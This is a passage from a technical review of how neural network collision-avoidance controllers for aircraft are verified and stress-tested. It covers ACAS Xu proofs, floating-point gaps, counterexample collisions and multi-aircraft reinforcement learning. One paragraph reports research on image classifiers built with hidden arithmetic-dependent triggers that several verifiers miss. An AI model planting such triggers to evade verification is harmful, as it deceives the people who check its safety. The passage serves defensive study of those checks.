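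The number of inputs and the width of their ranges are a bigger obstacle. The image properties cover slight changes to one picture, whereas a traffic property would have to cover aircraft anywhere in a sector. Halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, and about $4 \times 10^{22}$ for a network with 75. Three tools solved all 12 of the competition's properties that cover every state of a control system, but those systems have only two to six state variables.

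Smaller networks can also be harder to verify than larger ones. Two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of their 200 cases.

### Hard cases and wrong answers

No verifier is guaranteed to be fast. Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method whose running time always stays within a polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, each clause requires at least one of three statements $q_1, q_2, q_3$ to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

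$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

The result for each clause is 1 if any of its three terms is true and 0 otherwise. The results for all $n$ clauses can add up to $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

The ACAS Xu results show that the worst case need not arise in practice. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this does not always suffice. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per check, left about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks unresolved on image classifiers trained this way. For an air traffic system, an unresolved check would have to count as a failure, at least until the developer had divided the input region further or excluded it from the operational design domain.

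Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, the most of any, mainly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one.

Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is valid, but a false proof is harder to detect, and the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and nobody refuted them. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, agreement between tools is useful evidence, and three of them agree about ACAS Xu.

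### Arithmetic on the deployed computer

Most verifiers model a network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. The 64-bit format gives 1, and so does the 32-bit format if the computer does the subtraction first. The same network can therefore give different answers on different machines.

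Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on how the arithmetic is carried out. One classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and almost none in 32-bit. Another failed when a graphics processor handled one image at a time but worked when it handled ten together, because the order of the additions changed. They used four kinds of hidden trigger, and each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two.

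These networks were sabotaged, and training is very unlikely to produce such a trigger by accident. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for and found inputs on which an ordinary trained network broke a robustness guarantee that a verifier had given. Reluplex is also vulnerable because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated rounding error and resets its equations if the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee a correct answer.

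The best remedy for avionics is probably to make the deployed computer perform the network's arithmetic the same way every time. Szász and colleagues show that one common way of calculating limits on a network's outputs remains valid if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding. A developer can arrange this more easily for one small network on a dedicated computer than for a large one on shared graphics processors.

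Another remedy is to prove that the right advisory beats every other by a margin greater than the largest possible rounding error, so that rounding cannot change the choice. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem using limits on how fast a network's output can change.

Checking the deployed program would avoid the gap, but general-purpose program checkers do not yet do this well. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight of them on 912 problems. In the basic set-up, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC made no errors but answered only 162 problems.

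### What the proved properties leave out

People have to write the properties, and a property's exact definition can be narrower than its informal description. Property 3 says that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching. Its exact definition covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, with both aircraft flying faster than about 565 knots. These conditions cover roughly one part in 40 million of the networks' input space.

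The definition also covers only headings slightly to one side of exactly opposite. Relative heading runs from −π to π radians, and the property requires at least 3.10, which allows a deviation of up to 2.4 degrees. An intruder whose heading is one degree to the other side has a value near −π, so the proof does not cover it, although the danger is practically the same.

Developers could reduce this problem by deriving properties systematically instead of choosing examples. Katz and colleagues suggest combining Reluplex with the safe regions from Jeannin and colleagues. A verifier could then check that, under the assumptions behind those regions, the network chooses a safe advisory wherever one exists.

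Even proving every single decision correct would not show that aircraft stay apart. At the speeds in property 3, the two aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so an intruder 1,800 feet away arrives in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn begun at once moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. If the two aircraft are also at the same altitude, the network can satisfy the property and still issue its advisory far too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

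The proofs also treat the 45 networks separately. In flight, each advisory helps determine which network runs next, and the aircraft's resulting turn changes that network's inputs. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

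## The ACAS Xu neural networks in flight: proving that aircraft stay apart

To prove that aircraft stay apart, researchers must analyse the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the next inputs and helps determine which network runs next. Since 2019 several groups have proved parts of such systems safe. But Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the original ACAS Xu networks can steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision even when the sensors are perfect and the other aircraft flies straight.

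With five advisories to choose from every second, a one-minute encounter has $5^{60}$, or about $9 \times 10^{41}$, possible sequences, far too many to list. Most methods therefore track sets of states, but the errors in those sets accumulate. Suppose that at each step a program pads the set of possible positions by 50 feet on every side to be certain of including the true one. After a minute the padding is 3,000 feet, six times the horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision, so the set may include collisions that could never happen. Once the set includes both states where the advisory is a left turn and states where it is a right turn, the program must also follow both turns.

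### Following the aircraft forward through a grid

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the space of possible encounters into small cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach. Some ACAS X systems were not public, so they built two simplified ones with smaller networks: HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Their method has four steps:

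1. For each cell, a verifier called ReluVal finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in the cell.
2. For each of those advisories, the equations of motion give a region that is certain to contain the aircraft's state one second later.
3. Every cell that overlaps this region counts as reachable.
4. The program repeats the process until it reaches a near mid-air collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

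If the set stops changing and includes no collision, the system is safe for all later time, because further steps would add nothing new. If the program reaches a collision, that collision may be impossible in practice, because the method assumes that every point in a cell could produce any advisory possible somewhere in that cell.

For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the equipped aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The grid had 74.1 million cells, and ReluVal took 227 processor-hours to run 14.8 billion queries on them. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart if turns are exact and the intruder flies straight. The proof failed when they allowed slightly inexact turns. They then reduced the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The proof then held with turn errors of 0.2 degrees per second, but the networks alerted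 more often. They could not prove safety when the two aircraft had the same speed.

VerticalCAS had more room for error. Against an intruder in level flight, the proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The expected value for an ordinary climb or descent was 12.2 feet per second squared. At the limit of 5, the proved vertical distance was 101 feet when the aircraft first came within 500 feet horizontally, one foot more than the threshold. At a difference of 6 feet per second squared, the proved distance fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

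Delays and sensor errors could also make both systems keep reversing their advice. When the pilot could take three seconds to respond, VerticalCAS would advise a descent if the intruder was just above. But a pilot still following an earlier advisory might climb past the intruder, and the system would then advise a climb. A rule against a second reversal restored the proof. HorizontalCAS had a similar problem when its position readings could be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the distance to the intruder. In many cells it could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so it might alternate between them until the aircraft met. De Priester and colleagues later produced this weaving in simulation.

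### Advisories that a later one can still correct

Another approach is to find a property of single decisions that guarantees the safety of the whole encounter. Jeannin and colleagues' "safeable" advisories have this property because each leaves time for the next advisory to prevent a collision. If an encounter starts where a safeable advisory exists, and the network always chooses one, another will be available one second later, and so on until the aircraft have passed.

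Julian and colleagues used Reluplex to check nine vertical-advisory networks against this requirement. Reluplex handles only linear constraints, so they replaced the curved edges of the regions with straight segments and split the problem into 42,032 queries. In 3,957 of these, about 9 per cent, Reluplex found an input for which the network gave an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one existed. About two thirds of these bad advisories were "clear of conflict", some of them issued when a collision was imminent.

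Other counterexamples arose because the requirement is too strict. Suppose an intruder is at a height where the aircraft has just enough time to climb over it or descend under it. If the intruder were slightly higher, only descending would work, and if it were slightly lower, only climbing would. The network must therefore switch advisories at exactly that height, but a network that approximates a table will almost always switch slightly too high or too low. Julian and colleagues proposed checking only the states in which at least two advisories are safeable. That would remove the demand for an exact switch, but would leave open whether an aircraft could move from the checked states into the omitted ones.

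*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced an exact way to check networks against curved boundaries. The researchers applied it to eight vertical-advisory networks of the same size, using Jeannin and colleagues' original safe regions, so their guarantees have no time limit. With the intruder in level flight, the two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were not, and the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions for each. In one example, a network reversed an earlier advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision occurred six seconds later.

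Even the two positive results are narrow. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advisories, the largest source of counterexamples in the earlier check. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks as well. After an advisory to climb or descend, the system also switches to one of the six unsafe networks.

### Working backwards from a collision

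Bak and Tran analysed the 45 original ACAS Xu networks across their whole range of speeds, which is 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the equipped aircraft and up to 1,200 for the intruder. They quantised the state, rounding it to a grid before passing it to a network. The first grid had steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, which the program finds by running the network once. This method works for a network of any size or type and avoids the mismatch between exact and floating-point arithmetic that affects many verifiers.

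The search starts from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided all possible near mid-air collisions into pieces, using 4 squares for position, 11 and 12 bands for the two speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion. That makes 1,267,200 pieces. For a set of states $S$ that the aircraft entered while following advisory $a$, the possible states one second earlier are

$$\mathrm{Pre}(S, a, b) = \{\, x : f(x, a) \in S \ \text{ and } \ \pi_b(q(x)) = a \,\},$$

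where $f$ moves the aircraft forward one second, $q$ rounds the state and $\pi_b$ is the network that runs after advisory $b$. The program tries all five values of $b$ and repeats the calculation from whatever states it finds.

If no earlier states remain, the aircraft cannot reach that collision. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, it has found a complete path from outside the system's range to a collision. The equations of motion are linear while an advisory is in force, so the program can run them backwards exactly, and the sets do not grow as they do in the forward method.

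A path found this way is only guaranteed to be a collision in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks from its starting state without rounding. If the aircraft did not collide, they halved one of the grid steps and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or shows that the rounded system is safe. With the first grid, they usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

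### Why ideal conditions make the finding stronger

The model favors ACAS Xu by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder never turns. It also checks for collisions only once a second, so it can miss collisions but cannot report false ones.

For a proof of safety, these assumptions would be a serious limitation, because the proof would not cover an intruder that turned. For a collision they have the opposite effect. Let $N'$ and $W'$ be the measurement errors and disturbances in the ideal model, and $N$ and $W$ those in a realistic one. Since real sensors are sometimes accurate and real intruders often fly straight, the realistic model includes the ideal case:

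$$N' \subseteq N \ \text{ and } \ W' \subseteq W \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathcal{R}'_t \subseteq \mathcal{R}_t.$$

Any collision that can occur in the ideal model can therefore also occur in the realistic one. Earlier simulations of the networks had also produced near mid-air collisions, but because those simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, nobody could tell whether the networks were at fault. Bak and Tran's examples show that the networks were at fault in some encounters.

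### The collisions they found

In the most worrying example, the equipped aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. From the published starting state, the two would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. The networks output "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then a right turn that lasts almost a minute. The turn takes the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

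Another intruder, flying at 1,113 feet per second, approaches from ahead and to the left of an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range. The aircraft turns about 100 degrees until it is flying almost parallel to the intruder, which overtakes it and passes 309 feet away. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this collision by allowing an earlier turn. But the right turn moved the aircraft along the intruder's path instead of away from it. Given the starting positions, an equally gentle left turn begun at the same moment would have left about 2,700 feet between them.

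A third collision, in an encounter lasting 159 seconds, probably results from how the networks represent angles. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, the bearing input jumps from −π to π although the intruder has barely moved, and the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The same jump left a gap in one of Katz and colleagues' single-decision properties.

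Some examples are less damning. In one, the equipped aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second, and the two aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude. That counts as a near mid-air collision by only 1.5 feet.

Most of the failures involved a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. With the equipped aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, using a finer grid. But this range starts at about 590 knots, well above the 480 knots of a typical airliner in cruise. The proof also does not apply to the original networks, and Teuber and colleagues object that such methods verify only a surrogate. Developers could answer this objection by including the rounding step in the onboard software, as Bak and Tran suggest, but they would have to accept any resulting loss of performance.

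### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also ran 300 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions, in batches of 1.5 million. In half of the encounters the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and in the other half they converged from different altitudes. The same-altitude encounters produced an average of 17 near mid-air collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. The converging encounters produced an average of 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. The simulation drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole range instead of according to how often they occur, so these are not failure rates for real flights.

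Random simulation showed that the networks could fail when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but it found failures only when the intruder flew faster than 927 feet per second and the equipped aircraft slower than 453. The backward search found collisions with an intruder at 390 feet per second and with equipped aircraft at 882 and 964. Engineers who relied on the random runs might have concluded that the system was safe at those speeds.

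### Why other studies look more favourable

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the original ACAS Xu design by working forwards from the starting states, which they divided into 198,764 pieces. They followed the aircraft's motion continuously instead of once a second. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the starting states and had neither proved nor disproved its safety for the rest. These percentages are shares of possible starting positions and headings, not of real encounters. Coverage was lowest, at about 75 per cent, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right.

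*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, a University of Illinois study by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, covers much less. They combined a neural network verifier with Verse, a program that calculates the reachable states of interacting vehicles, and examined two encounters in which the equipped aircraft could start anywhere along a 2,000-foot line. None of its possible paths met the intruder's in one encounter, but about half did in the other. Crossing paths do not necessarily mean a collision, because the aircraft may reach the crossing at different times. Verse uses simulated examples to estimate how paths spread, with a statistical guarantee, so even the favourable result is weaker than a full proof.

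The models and starting states explain most of the disagreement:

| Study | Networks | Speed of equipped aircraft / intruder (feet per second) | Starting states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | 200 / 185 | Any position, 80 seconds before reaching the same altitude | Proved safe |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu | 700 / 600 | 8,000 feet apart, same altitude | Proved safe from 90.3% of states |
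| Puthumanaillam and colleagues, first encounter | ACAS Xu | 148 / 579 | One intruder position, about 51,000 feet away | No paths met |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues, second encounter | ACAS Xu | 690 / 1,147 | One intruder position, about 51,000 feet away | About half the paths met |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu | 100–1,200 / 0–1,200 | More than 60,760 feet apart, any direction | Collisions found |

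Whether the system can be proved safe depends most on the aircraft's speeds. When Bak and Tran fixed these at 200 and 185 feet per second, as Julian and Kochenderfer had, they also proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe. The proof took about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for Julian and Kochenderfer.

The starting distance also matters. Clavière and colleagues assumed that the sensors detect an intruder only at 8,000 feet and followed each encounter for up to 20 seconds. Their model could not include the collisions from behind and from the front left, which began with turns at more than 50,000 feet and took about a minute to develop.

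The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory reached a positive result with a different kind of network, one trained by reinforcement learning to avoid other aircraft. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes the demonstration, which used safeability to reduce the set of inputs to check. Teuber and colleagues note that the laboratory's method verifies simplified control outputs. The result shows that a learned controller can be built with verification in mind, but it does not apply to the ACAS Xu networks, which Bak and Tran found to be unsafe.

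The better verifiers of 2026 do not change that finding either, because the competition Ladner and colleagues describe still tests ACAS Xu only on single decisions.

### Training a network so that a proof is possible

Except for the Johns Hopkins team, all these groups worked on networks trained to match a table. A developer can instead choose the network, the reward and the operating conditions to make the proof easier. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another.

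They reduced the network's two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20 and replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs, which verifiers handle more easily. They removed overall speed and the current speed limit as separate inputs because these could encourage irregular paths. They changed the reward to measure distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical offsets, which matched the quantity used in the proof. They trained the network from starting points within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, which made the starting area 900 times smaller.

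These changes made it possible to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. The proof used k-induction, which examines a fixed number of consecutive steps from an arbitrary state, so the conclusion holds however long the flight lasts.

They also describe controllers trained together with a barrier function, which separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In the notation used earlier for reachable sets, and leaving out errors and disturbances, a barrier function $B$ must satisfy

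$$\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every starting state } x \in \mathcal{R}_0,\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x \in U,\\
B(f(x, \pi(x))) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The system starts where $B$ is zero or less, and no step can take it to where $B$ is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A verifier has to check only one step, so errors don't build up over a long encounter. The hard part is finding a suitable $B$. Mandal and colleagues trained a second neural network to represent it. Several methods that follow reachable sets forwards or backwards failed on the same docking problem, although its state is only two positions and two velocities.

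Mandal and colleagues were still working to extend the proof to larger starting distances, and Julian and Kochenderfer's more robust networks interrupted more flights. To get a proof, a developer in air traffic control might similarly have to accept a smaller operational design domain or more instructions per aircraft. Docking is also an easier test than a busy sector because it involves no other vehicle that turns unexpectedly.

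### From two aircraft to ten

The cost of a grid grows exponentially with the number of aircraft. In HorizontalCAS, three quantities describe an intruder at a fixed speed: two for its position and one for its heading. Julian and Kochenderfer used $M = 74.1$ million cells to cover them. Each further intruder has its own position and heading, and any of its cells can occur together with any cell of the others. For $n$ aircraft, the number of cells is therefore

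$$M^{\,n-1}.$$

| Aircraft | Cells on the HorizontalCAS grid | Cells with only ten values per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $7.4 \times 10^{7}$ | $10^{3}$ |
| 3 | $5.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $10^{6}$ |
| 5 | $3.0 \times 10^{31}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | $6.7 \times 10^{70}$ | $10^{27}$ |

Checking three aircraft would take about 1.9 million years on one processor if each cell took as long as it did for two aircraft. For ten aircraft, even the very coarse grid in the last column would take about 32 billion years on a computer that checked a billion cells a second. Treating the nine intruders as interchangeable would reduce the number of cells by a factor of 362,880, but the check would still take about 88,000 years. Variable speeds and altitudes would increase the number of cells again.

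Searching backwards would not avoid the problem. A collision involves only two aircraft, but if the learned controller takes all ten into account, the program cannot compute what the controller would have advised without the positions of the other eight.

Ten aircraft form only 45 pairs, so checking each pair separately would take little computation, but it would miss some failures. A turn that separates one pair can bring another together, and the conflicting messages that caused ACAS X to fail in some three-aircraft encounters cannot arise between two aircraft. One solution is to adopt the rule that British trainees learn and require every instruction to leave all aircraft safely separated even if no other instruction follows. Checking an instruction against this rule only requires comparing the 45 pairs of planned paths. If the instruction passes, issuing no further instruction is always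 safe, so the program never has to examine long sequences of instructions. The rule works only if aircraft keep to their planned paths within a known margin and each new arrival enters the sector already clear of the others.

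## Reinforcement learning for separating many aircraft: what breaks it in simulation

The proofs about neural networks that steer aircraft cover encounters between two aircraft. Since 2019 researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train policies for sectors with dozens of aircraft, but the evidence for those policies comes from simulators. Aircraft following these policies almost never lose separation in the sectors used for training, but the policies do much worse when the routes change, the range of available speeds narrows, or a few aircraft stop cooperating.

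### Thirty aircraft, each choosing its own speed

*Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) trained one of the first reinforcement learning policies for separating many aircraft, in this case on crossing and merging routes. *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) developed it further.

Every aircraft carries a copy of the same neural network and chooses its own speed, so no program on the ground coordinates the traffic. Every 12 seconds, about as long as en-route radar may take to update, each aircraft slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It cannot turn or leave its route, and altitude plays no part. All the aircraft are Airbus A320s.

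The network receives the aircraft's own speed, acceleration, route, distance to the sector exit and required separation. For each other aircraft, it receives the same values except the required separation, plus the distance between the two aircraft and each one's distance from the point where their routes cross. It ignores aircraft on routes that never cross the aircraft's own route, and those on a crossing route that have already passed the crossing.

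The number of other aircraft keeps changing, but the network's later layers need a fixed number of inputs. Brittain and colleagues solve this with attention, a method that merges the descriptions of all the other aircraft into one weighted average. If $s$ describes the aircraft itself and $h_i$ describes aircraft $i$, the weights $\eta_i$ and the average $c$ are

$$\eta_i = \frac{e^{\,s^\top W h_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,s^\top W h_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \eta_i h_i,$$

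where training sets the table of numbers $W$. The network can thus learn that a distant aircraft heading for the same crossing matters more than a closer one that will be gone by then. But the weights always add up to 1. Suppose one dangerous aircraft scores 2 points above each of the others. With a single other aircraft in view, the dangerous one gets 88 per cent of the weight, and with 14 others it gets 35 per cent. This may be one reason why such policies do worse in traffic denser than they trained on.

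The reward depends on the distance $d$, in nautical miles, to the closest other aircraft:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -\alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

minus 0.001 for each change of speed. Brittain and Wei set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.005, so the penalty shrinks from 0.085 at 3 miles to 0.05 just inside 10. (The 2020 paper lists $\delta$ as 0.05, which would turn the penalty into a bonus and is probably a misprint.)

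Brittain and colleagues trained a single network in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. The network learned from the experience of all the aircraft over 100,000 simulated runs, which took three to five hours on one workstation. They then tested it in 200 runs in each of three sectors with different crossing routes. A new aircraft entered each route every 3 to 6 minutes until 30 had entered. At 480 knots, successive aircraft on a route would be 24 to 48 nautical miles apart.

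On average, 29.99 of the 30 aircraft got through the first sector without a loss of separation, and all 30 did so in the second and third. When the aircraft chose their speeds at random, the averages were 17.77, 10.36 and 17.45. The results stayed the same with 10 to 100 aircraft per run, but the interval between arrivals did not change, so adding aircraft lengthened the runs without making the sector more crowded.

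### What the scores hide

Brittain and Wei reported that their 2019 policy resolved 99.97 per cent of conflicts at crossings and 100 per cent at a merging point. The first figure is actually the share of aircraft that got through safely (29.99 out of 30), not the share of conflicts resolved. Many of those aircraft would probably have been safe anyway, since between a third and three fifths got through in the later study's random runs.

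An average of 29.99 over 200 runs means that two aircraft out of 6,000 failed. The reported standard deviation, 0.141, is what a single run with 28 safe aircraft would produce, so there was one loss of separation. That outlier is the most important result for safety, but it doesn't affect the median, which is 30 because, as Brittain and Wei point out, it "removes any outliers". One loss of separation per 6,000 flights would mean nearly one a day in Maastricht's summer traffic. Where the policies had no failures in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent of runs by the $3/n$ rule.

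The tests were also lenient. They used a 3-mile threshold for loss of separation, whereas the usual en-route minimum is 5 miles. Brittain and Wei checked distances every 12 seconds. In that time, two aircraft crossing at right angles at 480 knots move 2.3 miles relative to each other, so they could pass as close as 2.8 miles between checks without being counted as a failure.

The reward can hide rare losses of separation during training too, because it adds safety and efficiency into one number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious policy changes speed 20 times per flight and never loses separation. A second policy changes speed only 5 times, but on one flight in a thousand it spends a minute, or five decisions, within 3 miles of another aircraft. Leaving aside discounting and the small penalties for being within 10 miles, the average penalties per flight are

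$$20 \times 0.001 = 0.020 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 5 \times 0.001 + \frac{5 \times 1}{1{,}000} = 0.010.$$

Training would favour the second policy. A penalty ten times larger for losing separation would reverse that choice, but a policy that lost separation once in 10,000 flights would then beat the cautious one by the same margin.

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained separate networks to estimate how much each action helps the aircraft reach its destination and how safe the action is. In their two-dimensional simulation, one aircraft flown by the learned controller can turn and change speed as it crosses the paths of other aircraft on fixed routes. The controller rejects actions with a low safety score and chooses the remaining action that scores best for progress. In 500 test cases with ten other aircraft,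 this reduced the collision rate from 11.8 to 2.0 per cent, but increased the average flight from 217 to 316 steps.

Separate scores reveal danger that a combined total hides. But the threshold in this system is the average safety score of the nine available actions, so some actions pass even when all nine are dangerous.

### Sectors the policy has never seen

A policy can perform worse in sectors where it wasn't trained. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) used the simplest sector, A, to train a policy of the same type as Brittain and colleagues' 2020 policy, then ran it in three other sectors without further training. It averaged 24.60 in sector B, where the 2020 policy had scored a perfect 30 after training there.

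They then added a module that re-checks each decision in two ways, without retraining the network. The first check deals with uncertain inputs. The module makes five copies of the observation, randomly changes each value by up to a tenth of its full range, and has the network choose an action for each copy. The module then selects the most common action.

The second check, Monte Carlo dropout, deals with gaps in what the network has learned. The module runs the network five times on the same observation, switching off some of its units at random each time. If the situation resembles the training data, the five runs tend to produce the same action. If it does not, the actions tend to vary, and the module picks one at random in proportion to how often each came up. The full module does this for each of the five altered observations and takes the majority vote, which requires 25 runs of the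 network per decision.

The table shows how many of 30 aircraft got through safely, averaged over 50 runs.

| Sector | No module | Altered inputs only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

Both checks helped in every sector, but using both together always did worse than using the better one alone. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. In sector D, about one aircraft in six lost separation even with the full module.

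The module helped most in dense traffic. When aircraft arrived every 2.6 to 3 minutes in sector C, the policy got 18.80 of 30 through safely without the module and 29.20 with it. In sector D, the module raised the number from 20.87 to 24.40.

The module always produces an action, and it treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. A provider could instead treat a split vote as a sign that the traffic has left the operational design domain, and call the fallback. That would require a study of how many failures follow a split vote and how long after the vote they occur.

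Newer work addresses the cause, training on a single layout. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, a 2026 paper on aircraft that can hover, trains its policy on two routes with end points placed at random within a circle of 30 nautical miles' radius. The routes can cross at any angle, so the policy cannot simply memorise one crossing. Two routes still leave out much of what makes a real sector difficult, such as several crossings close together.

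### A guided search with many aircraft

The stress tests of ACAS X looked for failures in encounters between two or three aircraft. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extended the method to 30 aircraft and to failures with more than one cause. The study tested the 2019 policy in a sector with two crossing routes, and again counted a loss of separation at 3 miles.

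They used three kinds of search. In the first, one, two or five of the aircraft ignore the policy and follow a second neural network, which earns a reward for getting close to others. Its training assigned these aircraft at random, so it could not rely on always being in front, for instance. The second search changes the speed limits for the whole sector while every aircraft follows the policy. After each test it predicts the number of failures $\mu(x)$ for every other setting $x$, with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, and next tries the setting with the highest

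$$\mu(x) + k\,\sigma(x).$$

The constant $k$ balances settings that look bad against settings nobody has tried. The third search combines the other two.

| Change to the sector | Failed aircraft per run, guided search | Failed aircraft per run, random choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 uncooperative aircraft | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 uncooperative aircraft | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 uncooperative aircraft | 5.30 | 5.20 |
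| New minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| New minimum and maximum speeds | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Uncooperative aircraft and new minimum speed | 7.00 | 4.80 |
| 5 uncooperative aircraft, 10 out of contact | 13.12 | 9.27 |

The rows for new speed limits give the worst setting each search found, so they do not estimate how often failures would occur in service. The guided search clearly beat random choices in most cases, but hardly at all with five uncooperative aircraft, where random behaviour already caused many failures.

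In the last row, ten aircraft lose contact with the others and hold their speed, like a pilot who ignores speed instructions. A further test had ten such aircraft and only one uncooperative one. An average of 5.48 aircraft per run failed in encounters between an aircraft out of contact and one following the policy, even though constant speed is the easiest behaviour to predict. The average was almost the same, 5.38, when the uncooperative aircraft acted at random, so the guided search did not cause these failures. The policy had learned among aircraft that all reacted to one another, and it seems to have relied on the other aircraft giving way.

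The normal speed range was 156 to 346 knots, and the search could only narrow it. With a narrower range, up to 5.4 of 30 aircraft failed even though all 30 followed the policy perfectly. An airliner at cruising altitude normally has a far smaller range of safe speeds, so even the normal setting was generous.

These results concern a 2019 policy, and newer policies may be more robust. Guo and colleagues chose simulation because they thought formal methods could not handle networks of this kind. That now looks too pessimistic for single decisions, since verifiers in 2026 handle much larger networks, but formal methods still cannot handle 30 aircraft interacting over half an hour.

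### When solving one conflict creates another

Some failures occur only with three or more aircraft. Suppose aircraft A and C fly the same route at 480 knots, with C 6 miles behind. A slows to 440 knots so that another aircraft, B, can cross ahead of it. C then closes on A at 40 knots, and in 90 seconds the gap shrinks to the 5-mile minimum. If C slows as well, it may reach the crossing at the same time as a fourth aircraft, D.

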